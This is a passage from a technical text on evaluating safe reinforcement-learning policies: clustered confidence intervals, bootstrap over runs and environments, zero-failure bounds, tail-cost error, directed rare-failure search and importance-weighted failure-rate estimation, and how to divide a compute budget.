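Suppose one policy runs for 111 episodes (the number of test patients per cohort in the diabetes study) in each of nine environments. Its mean costs, which are invented for this example, are 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 26 and 54, with an average of 22. The standard deviation across episodes within each environment is 20. If the tester treats all 999 episodes as independent, the 95% interval for the mean is 20.6 to 23.4, below the cost limit of 25. But to estimate how the policy would do in other environments of the same kind,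 the tester has only nine independent results, and the interval is 12 to 32.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, give a formula that explains the difference. The variance of the mean of $M$ correlated values, relative to the variance of a single value, is

$$\frac{1 + (M-1)\bar\rho}{M},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs. They derive it for training gradients, but it applies equally to episodic costs. In the example, two episodes from the same environment have a correlation of about 0.28 and two from different environments have none, so $\bar\rho$ is about 0.03. The 999 episodes are then worth about 31 independent ones. A million more episodes in the same nine environments would only reduce the standard error from 4.25 to 4.20.

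To get an honest interval for any set of results, the tester can resample whole groups instead of single episodes:

1. Draw $N$ environments at random from the $N$ tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $R$ training runs from the $R$ available in the same way.
3. Collect all the episodes for each drawn pair of run and environment, and calculate the mean, violation rate or CVaR.
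4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If each run had its own test environments, the tester should resample the runs first and then the environments within each run. If two masses were tested on the same layouts, each resample used to estimate their cost difference should use the same layouts for both, so that differences in layout difficulty largely cancel.

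Resampling cannot make up for having very few groups. With three training runs, an average of one resample in nine contains the same run three times, and the resulting intervals are usually too narrow. This is another reason to list each run's result.

### How many training runs

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of training runs affects the uncertainty in CRAX scores. They trained each of eight algorithms 20 times on each of the eight level 1 tasks and calculated the 95% interval for the final score. Half the width of this interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. With the ten runs used for their main results, it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway.

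These percentages average over reward and cost, so they don't show how many runs are needed to estimate cost alone. If cost behaves like the average, a mean cost of 24 from five runs would have an interval of about 19 to 29, which is too wide to tell whether the method meets a budget of 25. With ten runs on one of the easier tasks, the interval would be about 23 to 25.

An interval from a few runs can also be narrow by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. A tester who had only those three runs could not have known this. On the hardest tasks, the interval's half-width was still about 30% with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

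The tail results from Tetteh and Fleming show how little three runs can establish. SAC-Lagrangian's average CVaR on HalfCheetah is 597, with a standard deviation of 425 between runs. They calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs rather than the number of runs minus one, which makes it 18% smaller than the usual estimate. A standard 95% interval for the average would be 597 plus or minus about 1,300, although CVaR on this task can only lie between 0 and 1,000.

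### When no environment fails

Suppose a policy stays within budget in every test environment. If the true share of environments in which it fails is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Environments tested, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
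|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$. A single failure in 100 environments raises it from 3% to about 4.7%.

The bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. It assumes that the tester drew the environments independently and at random, fixed their number in advance, and did not use them to choose the policy. It also assumes that each verdict is correct, but if "failure" means a mean cost over 25, ten noisy episodes may miss a failure. The nine diabetes patients were the rest of a fixed group of ten, so even the 28% bound would apply only if that group were a random sample of a larger population.

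Very rare failures take many episodes to detect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes would have a 6.5% chance of producing no falls, so a tester could run more episodes than were used in training and wrongly conclude that the policy never falls.

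### Sampling error in tails and maxima

With 100 episodes, CVaR at 10% rests on only the ten costliest. For $M$ independent episodes, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + 0.9\,(\mathrm{CVaR} - q)^2}{0.1\,M}},$$

where $q$ is the cost at which the worst tenth begins and $s$ is the standard deviation of costs within that tenth. If the tail begins at 60, averages 110 and has a standard deviation of 50, the standard error is about 22 with 100 episodes and 7 with 1,000. If several of the ten worst episodes come from the same layout, the error is larger still.

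Tetteh and Fleming avoid that problem by running one episode per layout. They use the same 100 environment seeds to evaluate every policy, so algorithms tested on the same task should face the same layouts. This makes the comparison fairer, but an unusually easy set of layouts would lower every algorithm's tail cost.

Adding episodes can raise the highest observed cost but never lower it. If one tester runs a policy for 100 independent episodes and another runs the same policy for 1,000, the larger test will have the higher maximum 10 times out of 11, ignoring ties. A reader comparing the two maxima would usually conclude that the second tester's policy was more dangerous. To compare tests of different sizes, the testers can repeatedly draw 100 episodes from the larger test and average the maxima of those draws.

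The same effect raises the worst-environment cost when a test includes more environments, and noise raises it further. Suppose a policy has a true mean cost of 20 in each of 200 layouts, with a standard deviation of 20 between episodes. With ten episodes per layout, the highest of the 200 measured means will be about 37, although no layout is really over budget. The tester should therefore run fresh episodes in the layouts that looked worst and report the new figures. Resampling can't provide a useful interval for a maximum, since no resample contains a cost higher than the highest one observed.

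### Searching for rare failures

Most episodes in a random test take place in environments that the policy handles easily. A directed search concentrates on those where the policy is likely to fail, but a good policy fails too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using records from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. They trained a neural network on those records to predict failure from the starting conditions. They then generated many starting conditions, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

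The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a humanoid's fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, it found a crash in 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. Replaying the conditions that had caused failures in training took about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, and found no failures for one humanoid policy. The search relies on the final policy failing in ways related to its earlier failures, so it can miss a new kind of failure.

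A recent successor, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains a model on the step-by-step training log to simulate how an episode would unfold, rather than predicting success or failure directly from a configuration. It ranks configurations by their predicted chance of failure and runs 50 in the real simulator. The best versions found on average 14.5 new failures on a parking task, 21.5 on a humanoid task and 12.2 on a driving task. Random testing found fewer than one on the parking and driving tasks and at most four on the humanoid task.

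Xu and colleagues also identify two ways such counts can be misleading. Outcomes recorded during training may be out of date. When the researchers re-ran the driving configurations with the final policy, 10% of the results changed. A search that starts from known failures can also find the same failures again. On the driving task, one search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of failures already in the log.

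The failures in these studies are crashes, falls and unfinished tasks. When the safety constraint is a cost budget, the tester has to either define failure as an episodic cost above some limit or train the predictor on cost itself.

### From finding failures to estimating their frequency

The share of failures in a directed search is not the policy's failure rate. The humanoid search by Xu and colleagues found new failures in 43% of its tests, but when they re-ran the logged configurations, the final policy failed on only 6.6% of them. They use their risk score only for ranking and warn that it may not be a calibrated probability.

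Importance weights can correct for the search if the tester knows how much more often it selected each environment. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of environment $x$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the search. The estimated failure rate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, F_t,$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if test $t$ failed and 0 otherwise. Replacing $F_t$ with episodic cost gives an estimate of expected cost.

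Suppose 1% of layouts have a narrow gap between hazards. The policy fails in half of these and in 0.1% of the rest, so its true failure rate is about 0.6%. A search draws narrow-gap layouts half the time. 1,000 tests would produce, on average, 250 failures in the 500 narrow-gap layouts and 0.5 in the other 500, a raw failure rate of 25%. Each narrow-gap failure has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and each other failure has a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. The weighted total is about 6, and dividing it by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of 0.6%.

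The correction works only if the search can reach every environment in which the policy might fail. A search that drew only narrow-gap layouts would give an estimate of 0.5% and miss the remaining 0.1%, however many tests were run. Very large weights are also a problem, because one rare failure can then dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds the weights by sampling from a mixture, and uses this method to certify the probability of rare failures. For instance, if a tester draws at least 20% of environments from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 5.

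$q(x)$ is hard to calculate for a hill-climbing search, so the search can find failures but can't readily estimate how often they occur. To estimate this, Uesato and colleagues instead draw environments from the original distribution and accept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They run the policy only on accepted environments and divide each outcome by that environment's acceptance probability. They then multiply the average by the mean acceptance probability, which they can calculate without running the policy.

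Estimating a failure rate still takes far more episodes than finding one failure. This method needed 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid. To come within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, it needed 15,000 episodes, and random testing needed 510,000.

Importance weights become harder to use when the search changes the disturbance or sensor noise at every step, because an episode's weight is then the product of all its per-step ratios. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) sample from a distribution that depends on the current state, and report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four such systems. Where possible, searching over parameters that stay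 fixed for the episode, such as mass or layout, is simpler.

### Dividing a fixed compute allowance

Suppose a tester can afford 100 million simulator steps, a training run takes 10 million and an episode takes 1,000. A small pilot study suggests standard deviations of 5 between training runs, 12 between layouts and 20 between episodes. The variance formula then gives these standard errors for the mean cost in one test condition:

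| Training runs | Layouts | Episodes per layout, per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2,592 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 23 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 277 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 250 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 1 | 1.8 |

Every row uses almost the whole allowance. Using only nine layouts is the worst mistake, and five more training runs hardly help until the tester adds layouts. A layout generator can produce new layouts with almost no extra work, so the best way to estimate the mean is to run one episode in each of many layouts. Repeated episodes are needed only to measure individual layouts.

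A full test also has to choose checkpoints, cover several conditions and look for rare failures. With eight training runs, 20 million steps remain, or 2,500 episodes per policy:

| Purpose | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| Choosing among 5 checkpoints on 100 validation layouts | 500 |
| 300 training layouts, training mass | 300 |
| 300 test layouts, training mass | 300 |
| The same 300 test layouts, 30% heavier | 300 |
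| Ten fresh episodes in each of the 30 worst layouts, at both masses | 600 |
| Directed search on other layouts, with known sampling probabilities | 500 |

With 300 test layouts, CVaR at 10% is computed from 30 episodes per policy instead of ten, and a policy with no failures has an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. The fresh episodes give a fairer estimate of cost in the worst layouts. The tester should report them and the directed search results separately from the 300 random episodes, because including them would bias the mean upwards.

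The standard error of the mean cost on the test layouts is about 1.9. With only eight training runs, the 95% interval extends roughly 4.6 either side of the mean, so the measured cost would have to be about 20 or lower for the whole interval to fall within a budget of 25. For a single policy, the interval extends only about 2.6 either side, and using 2,000 test layouts would reduce that to about 1.

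The best way to divide steps between training runs and test episodes depends on the length of training. For Tetteh and Fleming's million-step runs, 1,000 full-length test episodes would take as many steps as another training run. For Tomilin and colleagues' 500-million-step runs on Reach, 1,000 test episodes would take only 0.04% as many steps as one training run, so there is little reason to stop at 128 episodes.
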